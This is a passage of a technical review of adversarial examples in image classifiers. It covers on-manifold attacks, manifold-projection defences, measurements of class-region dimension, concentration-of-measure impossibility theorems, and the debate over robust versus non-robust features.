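Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder and $\eta$, which they set to 0.3, limits the change to each number in the code. For real images they trained a separate generative model on each class, so that changing the code should not change the true label. They found on-manifold examples for FONTS, handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, although on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. One attack removed the tail of an 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. Some examples were doubtful because the decoders were imperfect. A few of the generated letters were misshapen, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic.

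So an adversarial example can fool a network without leaving the manifold. Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, because the data distribution could produce them. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks at each size. As more data lowered the test error, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, a relationship that was clear for FONTS and handwritten characters and looser for clothing. The success rate of ordinary attacks, which aren't restricted to the manifold, barely changed unless the networks had adversarial training.

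Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also improved accuracy on ordinary images, especially when the true manifold was known and training images were few. The gain was smaller when a generative model approximated a more complicated manifold. Training on worst-case shifts and rotations restored the gain without a generative model, and worked better than training on random ones. Ordinary adversarial training on FONTS needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network also having to learn noise patterns that don't occur in the data.

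The claim that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization" is a little too strong. Test error measures how often a classifier is wrong, while an attack measures how close the nearest mistake is. A classifier could make very few mistakes that still lie close to many correctly classified images. Test error and attack success fell together in the networks tested, but this doesn't show that they always must.

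### Projecting inputs back to the manifold

If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, an obvious defence is to replace each input with the nearest image a generative model can produce, then classify that image. Several groups built such defences in 2017 and 2018. Stutz and colleagues report that specialised attacks had already broken many published defences of various kinds. They also cite a re-examination by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in which only adversarial training proved effective.

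Even a perfect projection onto the data manifold would leave on-manifold adversarial examples unchanged. A real projection can also move an image much farther than the attack did, and may remove details the classifier needs. An attacker can also design a perturbation against the projection and the classifier together, so that the classifier gets the projected image wrong.

Diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea with a newer kind of generative model. Salvatore and colleagues list it among the notable alternatives to adversarial training, but they note that the leading defences on RobustBench are extensions of adversarial training, some of which use diffusion models to generate extra training images. Those defences use the diffusion model only before deployment, so the attacker faces an ordinary classifier.

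### How much of image space does a class occupy?

Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation. They examine all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, wherever those inputs lie. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^n : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the class. To sample from it, they start with uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises this probability, clipping pixel values to the permitted range. They stop once the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension from up to a million samples.

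For an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy, the region of images assigned to one class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the two-neighbour method estimated its dimension as at least 500. For natural images of one class, the same measures give only about 10 and 20. For an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers conclude that networks accept exponentially more images as cats than people would. If the "cat" region nearly fills image space, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

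A simple model makes the argument quantitative. Suppose the region is a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a random centre, and choose an image uniformly from the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

$$\frac{n-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac d6} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The 6 appears because each coordinate of a random point in the cube has variance 1/12, so the difference between two such points has variance 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in $n-d$ directions, and each of these adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other $d$ directions together, the image is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers $R$ of that.

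Salvatore and colleagues report that, with 3,072 inputs and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The formula gives only 11 at full dimension, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so understates the effect of the short axes. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of 7.1, or 14 times the usual attack budget of 0.5, so the model doesn't explain why perturbations of length 0.3 succeed.

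High dimension also doesn't guarantee that a region is close, because once a region has full dimension, its size determines the distance. For example, a ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, yet by the same formula a random image is typically 21.6 away from it, compared with 22.6 between two random images.

### Eighteen networks and a nonsense prompt

The explanation predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell from about 3,060 for the undefended network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from random noise to the sampled region rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same trend. Dimension and robustness were similarly related in a smaller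 set of ImageNet networks.

For most networks the samples looked like noise. In the most robust networks, samples from a few classes were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, and these classes had some of the lowest participation ratios, from 80 to 140 in a network with 71% robust accuracy. But low dimension doesn't seem necessary for moderate robustness, since a network with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as the undefended network's average.

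They also tested the picture-and-text model CLIP, defining the set as every image whose vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the prompt's vector. For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio exceeded 135,000, compared with about 20 for natural photographs. A control prompt, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", gave a result indistinguishable from those for meaningful prompts.

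Salvatore and colleagues take this as further evidence of a mismatch between machine and human perception. But the control suggests that the measured dimension has little to do with the concept in the prompt. Natural photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple prompt, so the set for "bedroom" excludes ordinary photographs of bedrooms.

### What does 3,060 measure?

Strictly speaking, every one of these regions has full dimension. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if an image gets a probability of 0.95, all sufficiently similar images get more than 0.9, and the region contains a small $n$-dimensional ball. This is true of both the most robust network and the undefended one. It is also true of human perception, because people still see a cat in a photograph after a little noise is added to every pixel. The figures of 3,060 and 250 therefore describe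 how widely the samples spread. Comparing them with figures for natural images compares all the images a network assigns to a class with high probability to the much smaller set of pictures that people take.

The spread depends heavily on where the search starts. For $N$ independent samples of pure $n$-dimensional noise, the participation ratio is about $n/(1+n/N)$. With a million samples, that is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, close to the values for the undefended networks. If such a network needs only a small change to the noise before it classifies it as a cat with high confidence, the final samples are still mostly noise. Their frequency spectrum supports this explanation, because for undefended networks it is nearly flat, like that of white noise. If every search started from an image of a single random colour, and the changes were just as small, the participation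 ratio would be about 3.

### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

The two predictions that Salvatore and colleagues tested are not independent, because the distance and the dimension come from the same searches. When a short move from noise is enough, the samples stay spread out like noise. When a longer move is needed, the network's gradients have more influence on the result, and the samples can become more alike. The correlation with robust accuracy could therefore arise because robust networks require larger changes everywhere. That doesn't show that dimension is the cause, but it is still informative, because the networks' adversarial training used perturbed photographs, not random noise.

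The fixed 90% threshold may exaggerate the pattern because it is harder for robust networks to reach. They typically give only 60 to 70% probability to test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. With two classes, reaching 90% requires a difference of 2.2 between the scores. Dividing all of a network's scores by three would not change its decisions or its true robust accuracy, but the original difference would have to be 6.6 to reach the threshold. The search would therefore have to go farther, and the measured dimension could change.

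Earlier work found the opposite correlation for another kind of robustness. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, searched for images of a class within random flat slices of image space. In three dimensions, a plane and a line usually meet but two lines usually don't. By the same logic, the smaller the slice needed to reliably meet a class region, the higher the region's dimension. They also estimated more than 3,000 dimensions for each CIFAR-10 class in an ordinary network. But networks with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy on noisy or otherwise corrupted images, and both wider networks and larger training sets raised the dimension.

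The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks and their measure differs from the participation ratio. Still, the results make it hard to treat high dimension as harmful in itself. A causal test would have to lower the dimension without adversarial training and then measure robust accuracy. The 18 networks can't be used for this test because they were not trained to reduce dimension, and their robustness came mainly from adversarial training, which could also have changed their dimension.

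## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Another group of theorems considers how much probability a region contains rather than its dimension. If inputs are spread out over enough dimensions, almost all of them lie close to any region that holds a modest share of them. If natural images had this property, called concentration of measure, every image classifier would be vulnerable to small perturbations, however it was trained.

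### Why a small region lies near almost every point

The standard example is a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The squared coordinates of each point add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, or 0.018 for $n = 3{,}072$. Whichever direction we call north, about 95% of the surface then lies within 0.036 of the equator. A short step from the southern hemisphere therefore reaches most of the northern one. More exactly, the points within $\varepsilon$ of a hemisphere, measured along the surface, make up at least

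$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

of the sphere. With 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 98.7%.

The same reasoning applies to a small region of any shape. Suppose a classifier makes mistakes on a share $\mu$ of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the arrangement that keeps these mistakes farthest from everything else is a single round cap at the north pole. One coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, so the edge of the cap is at height

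$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

above the equator, where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. For an error rate of 1%, the numerator is 2.33 and the height is 0.042. Since most points are close to the equator, they are typically about 0.042 from the nearest mistake, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface ends 11 degrees from the pole. In 3,072 dimensions, a cap covering 1% comes within 2.4 degrees of the equator. If the cap represents a classifier's errors, greater accuracy moves its edge away from the equator very slowly. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, roughly doubles the distance to 4.9 degrees.

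### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their classifier has to decide which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. An attacker who keeps the input on its sphere can't change its true class.

In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet a PGD attack that moved only along the sphere, and so stayed exactly on the data manifold, found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no mistakes.

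Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier with error rate $\mu$ on this task in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$. At a fixed error rate, this bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. They compared the bound with 60 trained networks, using three architectures, five training set sizes and four runs of each combination. The architectures ranged from a network with one hidden layer of squaring units to an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million weights. For all 60 networks, the average distance was close to the largest possible at their error rates. On this task, the only way to make such networks much more robust is to reduce their error rate.

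The network with no observed mistakes fits the bound a little less well. It was tested on ten million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is probably below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the largest average distance the bound allows is at least 0.22. The measured average is only 0.18, so geometry accounts for most of this network's fragility but perhaps not all of it.

Geometry does not make the mistakes themselves unavoidable either. The decision boundary of the squaring network is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. It separates the spheres perfectly if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. The network reached such a solution when it was trained on 50 million points. With one million, most of its 500 coefficients fell outside that range, but its estimated error rate was still at most $10^{-11}$ because the wrong coefficients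 average out at a typical point. An attacker can cause a mistake by moving the point towards the axes where the coefficients are wrong. Training that started from a perfect solution lowered the average loss but created adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

The result doesn't carry over to handwritten digits. They vary much more in some directions than in others, so the position of an error region can matter much more than its size. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST by cutting off one end of the principal component with the largest variance. The region contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 from a digit. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had mistakes only 1.3 away, so mistakes could be about five times as far away at a similar error rate. A cut along a component with low variance produced a region that contained only 0.01%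 of the digits but was on average 0.084 away, as boundary tilting would predict.

### Theorems that cover every classifier

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalises the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution of inputs. A distribution is concentrated if, for any set that holds at least half the probability, nearly all the rest lies within a short distance of that set. Examples include Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces where concentration grows stronger with dimension. The theorem uses the error-region definition, so it applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes.

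Images of uniform random static are concentrated in this sense. An error region that contains 1% of them lies within a distance of 0.93 of at least half of them, however many pixels they have. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that find perturbations into such a region in polynomial time when the coordinates of the input are independent, which is true of the pixels in static but not in photographs.

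Dohmatob's "no free lunch" theorem (2019) extends this approach to data on more general manifolds and relates ordinary accuracy to robust accuracy. It too applies only to classifiers that make mistakes, and its bound is useful only if each class is spread fairly evenly over its manifold.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues removed the need for mistakes in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. They assume instead that the probability density of class $c$, over the cube of possible images, never exceeds some number $U_c$. Uniform static has $U_c = 1$, the lowest possible value. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to the class, then a random image from that class is either misclassified already or within $\varepsilon$ of an image with another label, with probability at least

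$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The original statement of the theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the proof to correct. The proof resembles the one for the sphere. Points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, so at most a share $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ of the cube is farther than $\varepsilon$ from all of them. At most $U_c$ times this share of the class's images can lie in that safe region.

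For uniform static and $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability is at least 99.3%. But $U_c$ grows extremely fast as a class becomes less spread out. If each of 3,072 pixel values independently covered only half its range, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the formula would give a probability above zero only when $\varepsilon$ reached about 26, which is nearly the Euclidean length of a mid-grey image. At the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5, the formula gives a probability above zero only if $U_c$ is below 6.9, so the class would have to occupy at least a seventh of the cube. The formula is the same for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, and at 8/255 it doesn't give a probability above zero even for uniform static.

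Shafahi and colleagues leave open whether adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs. They call the question ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data and on the attacker. They suspect that more varied image classes are more vulnerable. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 inputs, close to the 3,072 of CIFAR-10, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. This is consistent with a lower $U_c$ for CIFAR-10, but the datasets also differ in how far apart their classes are, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

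### When images come from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) made a different assumption in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assume that a generator $g$ produces every image from a code $z$ of $d$ independent normal numbers, and that changing the code by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. The codes are concentrated, and the smoothness of the generator passes this on to the images. If no class contains more than half the images, the share of images within $\eta$ of one that the classifier labels differently is at least

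$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$, this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues compare $2L$ with the size of an image by rescaling the images so that their average length equals that of the codes, about $\sqrt d$. With $L = 1$, the perturbation is then 20% as long as the average image for $d = 100$ and 2% for $d = 10{,}000$. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula. Every classifier is fragile here because the data vary in many independent ways.

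The perturbed image is also an output of the generator, and the theorem applies to any classifier, including a person. So if people resist small perturbations, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

To compare real classifiers with this limit, they trained generators that produce images from 100 numbers, using CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN. For CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees that at least a quarter of the images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10% of an image's length. In practice, perturbations of at most 0.02% of an image's length fooled undefended networks on a quarter of the images, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained network. On SVHN, the limit was 36%, while the networks failed at between 0.4% and 1.4%.

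Real networks are therefore between about 25 and 500 times more fragile than this theorem requires. Some of the gap comes from a conservative estimate of the generator's smoothness. Measured in the codes, where smoothness has no effect, the networks came within a factor of two to seven of the limit. Even so, the limit leaves much room for classifiers that are more robust in image space.

### When can a robust classifier exist?

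Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if some classifier is robust, at least one class must be localised, with nearly all its probability in a region of exponentially small volume. They call such a class "concentrated", although this is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which makes a region's neighbourhood large.

The proof considers the region $A$ in which the classifier predicts the class. An image that withstands perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ must lie at least $\varepsilon$ inside $A$. If all possible inputs fit in a ball of radius 1, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits the volume left after removing a layer of thickness $\varepsilon$ from $A$:

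$$\mathrm{Vol}(A^{-\varepsilon}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \le e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

A ball around mid-grey that contains every possible CIFAR-10 image has radius 27.7, so a budget of 0.5 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.018$. The robust images must then fit into about $5 \times 10^{-25}$ of the volume of $A$. Restricting every pixel value to 98% of its range would shrink a region by about as much, so real image classes should meet this condition easily.

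The theorem also assumes that all the data lie more than $\varepsilon$ from the edge of the ball. This assumption alone confines the data to a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of the ball's volume. Assuming that a robust classifier exists strengthens the conclusion only by replacing the volume of the ball with that of one decision region.

Localised classes aren't enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues define strong localisation. Each class must have all but a share $\delta$ of its images in some set $S_k$, and at most a share $\gamma$ of them within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. A robust classifier then exists. It gives label $k$ to every point that lies within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ but not of any other class's set. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ leaves an image from $S_k$ within $\varepsilon$ of that set, and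 if the image started more than $2\varepsilon$ from the other sets, it is still more than $\varepsilon$ from them. The classifier therefore fails on at most a share $\delta + \gamma$ of images.

This proof uses the separation between the classes, not their volume, so it holds in any number of dimensions. It doesn't show how to find the sets $S_k$, which could be very complicated for classes such as cats and dogs.

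One of their examples shows how localisation avoids the impossibility results. On a high-dimensional sphere, the first class occupies a cap with an angular radius of 0.1, and its points' angles from the pole are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is unbounded near the pole, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues places no limit on robustness. A flat boundary at the cap's edge is robust. For perturbations of 0.01, it fails on 10% of the first class and almost none of the second, whose points are nearly all close to the equator.

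### A classifier for data near a union of subspaces

Pal and colleagues then built a classifier for data in which each class lies near its own low-dimensional linear subspace. It uses the training images $s_1, \dots, s_M$ as the atoms of a dictionary and looks for a sparse combination of them that approximates the input $x$. The method is basis pursuit, as in the work of Romano and colleagues, but the classifier reads off the answer from the equivalent dual problem. It multiplies the input by a constant $\lambda$ and finds the closest point $d$ to $\lambda x$ that satisfies

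$$|s_i \cdot d| \le 1 \quad \text{for every training image.}$$

These conditions describe a solid with flat faces. If $\lambda x$ lies outside it, $d$ is on the surface, where some of the conditions hold with equality. The sparse combination can use only the training images corresponding to those conditions, and the classifier takes a majority vote of their labels.

Suppose there are just two training images, (1, 0) with label A and (0, 1) with label B, and $\lambda = 2$. The conditions describe a square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. Multiplying the input (1, 0.2) by $\lambda$ gives (2, 0.4), and the closest point in the square is (1, 0.4), which touches only the face that belongs to A. The answer stays the same for every input whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. An attacker could move the input any distance to the right without changing its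 label, but moving it up by 0.3 brings it to the edge of the guaranteed region. In general, the guarantee covers a polyhedron around the input that extends without limit in the directions of the training images that support the answer.

They tested the classifier on MNIST, with 10,000 training images scaled to length 1, and it classified about 97% of a sample of 100 test digits correctly. They compared it with a network protected by randomized smoothing. At perturbations of length 0.06, the smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level expected from guessing. They then ran an attack restricted to the polyhedron within which the new classifier's answer is guaranteed not to change. This attack brought the smoothed network's actual accuracy below 10% at perturbations of length about 0.4, while the guarantee ensured that the new classifier kept its 97%. A separate attack without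 this restriction did find adversarial examples for the new classifier.

The results show that a classifier can use the structure of the data to resist some large perturbations, but they don't establish that it is more robust overall. Calculating the largest Euclidean perturbation it can withstand takes too much computation in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features computed by a neural network and left open whether small changes to the pixels could disrupt those features.

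### How localised are real images?

Other researchers, including Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues in 2019, had already estimated how concentrated MNIST and CIFAR-10 are, but only at one low resolution each. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the images in three datasets to several sizes and measured how localisation changes with resolution. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, to be classified by which of ten generators produced them.

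For each class, they found the smallest box that contains all its images, with sides along the class's principal components. The localisation exponent is

$$\lambda_c = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{n},$$

so $e^{-\lambda_c}$ is the typical (geometric mean) side of the box. The average exponent for VegSeed was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, which means that the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The averages rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

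A box of this kind has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so flips, rotations, crops and other edits brought each class to about 30,000 images. At 96 by 96 pixels, that is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions, and the box comes out too small by chance. For independent random noise, a standard formula from random-matrix theory gives an error of about 0.03 in the exponent at the smallest image size and 0.4 at the largest. The error may be larger for real classes because edited copies of 300 photographs aren't independent.

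All the classes also share much of the localisation. The exponent for the whole VegSeed dataset rose from 0.43 to 2.31, so the difference between it and the average exponent for a single class grew only from 0.37 to 0.60. Neighbouring pixels are similar in any photograph, and this alone makes the box thin in most directions. The exponents are therefore weak evidence of whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

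They are still high enough to make the impossibility bound useless. A class confined to its box has $U_c$ of at least $e^{n\lambda_c}$, so for large $n$ the bound gives a positive probability only if the mean squared error of the perturbation exceeds about $\lambda_c/\pi$. For VegSeed at 32 by 32 pixels, this threshold is 0.25, a root-mean-square change of half the brightness range. Attacks on their classifiers succeeded with mean squared errors below 0.001.

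Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the bound to targeted attacks. For spread-out classes, the perturbation needed to reach a chosen region that fills a tenth of the cube is at most 0.86 longer in Euclidean length than the untargeted bound, regardless of the number of pixels. The proof relies on the same density assumption that their measurements contradict. In practice, targeted attacks on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones at 64 by 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400 by 400. For ResynthDB, the ratio was 3.5 at the smallest size and 3.9 at the largest.

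### Does a higher resolution need a smaller perturbation?

The attack experiments used 192 networks: four architectures, each with no defence or one of three defences, trained at four resolutions on each of three datasets. Robustness was measured as the mean squared error needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this error fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed between 64 and 400 pixels a side, almost 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB.

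A fall in mean squared error doesn't mean that the whole perturbation became shorter, because $n$ rose at the same time. Multiplying their published errors by $n$ and taking the square root gives these Euclidean lengths:

| Pixels a side | VegSeed mean squared error | VegSeed length | As a share of a mid-grey image | Food-30 length | ResynthDB length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.000667 | 2.9 | 5.2% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
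| 128 | 0.000100 | 2.2 | 2.0% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 0.0000736 | 3.8 | 1.7% | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 0.0000432 | 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.2 | 1.3 |

By this calculation, the total perturbation doesn't shrink steadily on any of the three datasets, and on Food-30 it grows at every step, though more slowly than the length of the image. The perturbation for VegSeed drops between 64 and 128 pixels, but the most robust network also changes there, from an EfficientNet at 64 pixels to a ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. All the perturbation lengths come from a PGD attack, so shorter perturbations may exist.

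An argument that Shafahi and colleagues used for enlarged digits suggests that the larger images don't have to be easier to attack. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 256-pixel image gives a 64-pixel image, and it can't increase the mean squared error of a perturbation. Fooling a classifier that averaged the image and then applied the best 64-pixel VegSeed network would therefore take a mean squared error of about 0.000667, if the averaged images resemble the ones that network was trained on. Fooling the best network trained directly on 256-pixel images took only a ninth of that. The averaging classifier would probably be less accurate on clean photographs, since accuracy typically rose with resolution, but it would be more robust than any network that training on the large images produced.

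## Do classifiers rely on real but fragile patterns?

The geometric limits allow classifiers far more robust than the ones training produces. Training may not find them because it rewards only accuracy, and faint patterns in the data can predict the label well even if they are easy to reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations work by changing such patterns. On this view, a network that misclassifies a perturbed image is responding to evidence that people can't see, rather than malfunctioning.

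### Robust and non-robust features

For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful if enough of the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

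$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but isn't $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

For a linear feature with weights $w$, an attacker with a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ lowers the usefulness by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Because features are scaled to unit variance, $\|w\|_2$ is large in directions where the data vary little. If the standard deviation along a direction is 0.01, $\|w\|_2$ is 100, so a budget of 0.01 lowers the usefulness by 1, the maximum any feature can have. Features in low-variance directions are therefore fragile, however well they predict the label.

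Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers this definition of non-robust features vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the data and differs only on other inputs. The case for fragile patterns therefore depends more on the experiments than on the definition.

### The classifier's ruler and the attacker's

Ilyas and colleagues analyze an example of two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best guess for the label is the sign of $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Because of the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$, the classifier measures distance in standard deviations, while the attacker's budget is set in pixel values.

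Suppose there are two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and $\mu = (1, 0.02)$. The best score is $x_1 + 200x_2$, which classifies 98.7% of points correctly. The first coordinate alone would classify 84.1% correctly, so the second carries real information about the class. But moving the point at the centre of a class by 0.025, almost entirely along $x_2$, brings it to the decision boundary. If the classifier used only $x_1$, the same point would have to move by 1 to reach the boundary.

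The boundary is tilted here because the second coordinate predicts the class. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the boundary was also tilted, but the second coordinate had nothing to do with the class. The attacker had to move that coordinate by 154 standard deviations in their example, compared with 2.5 here.

Adversarial training learns the same means but a different covariance. For small budgets, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, it replaces $\Sigma$ with

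$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With $\lambda = 100$, the learned variance of the second coordinate rises about 110-fold and that of the first hardly changes. The classifier then gives $x_2$ much less weight. The distance to the boundary grows from 0.025 to 0.49, and accuracy falls to 85.0%.

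However, Gaussian examples can be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on a simple Gaussian task, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data, but nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10.

### A task where accuracy costs robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The first input equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ inputs is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

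With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of any one weak input matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time. An attacker can reduce that accuracy to 0.1% by shifting every weak input by $2\eta = 0.06$ toward the wrong label. If $p = 0.95$, the first input matches the label only 95% of the time, but no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its sign.

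Their theorem covers every classifier. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

To be more than 95% accurate, a classifier has to rely on the weak inputs in some cases where the first input is wrong. An attacker can take an example whose first input is right and make it look exactly like one of those cases from the other class. Examples with a correct first input are 19 times as common, so each percentage point of accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. The limit is 76% at 96% accuracy and 19% at 99%. More training data can't raise it, because it comes from the task itself.

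With 3,072 weak inputs and $\eta$ adjusted to keep the same accuracy, this attack has length 6, about 11% of the length of the input. DeepFool fooled a small CIFAR-10 network with perturbations only 2.3% of the length of the input, so a trade-off of this size wouldn't explain all of that network's fragility.

People seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly, which suggests that photographs may not force a trade-off between the two. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. They also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images but lowered it when there were many. The effect on ordinary accuracy also depends on the training method. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports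 that a modified form of adversarial training improved both ordinary and robust accuracy.

### Removing fragile patterns from the training set

If ordinary training produces fragile networks because the images contain fragile patterns, removing the patterns should make it produce robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't remove them directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

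1. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, and record the activity $g(x)$ of the network's last layer before the class scores.
2. Pick another training image at random, without regard to its label.
3. Change its pixels by gradient descent until its activity is close to $g(x)$.
4. Add the result to the new training set with the label $y$.

The random starting image has no connection with the label $y$, so the features that still predict $y$ should mainly be those the robust network uses. A new network trained normally on these images had good accuracy on ordinary test images and kept some of that accuracy under attack. In a control experiment with an undefended network as the filter, training on the resulting images gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images weren't just encoding the first network's weights.

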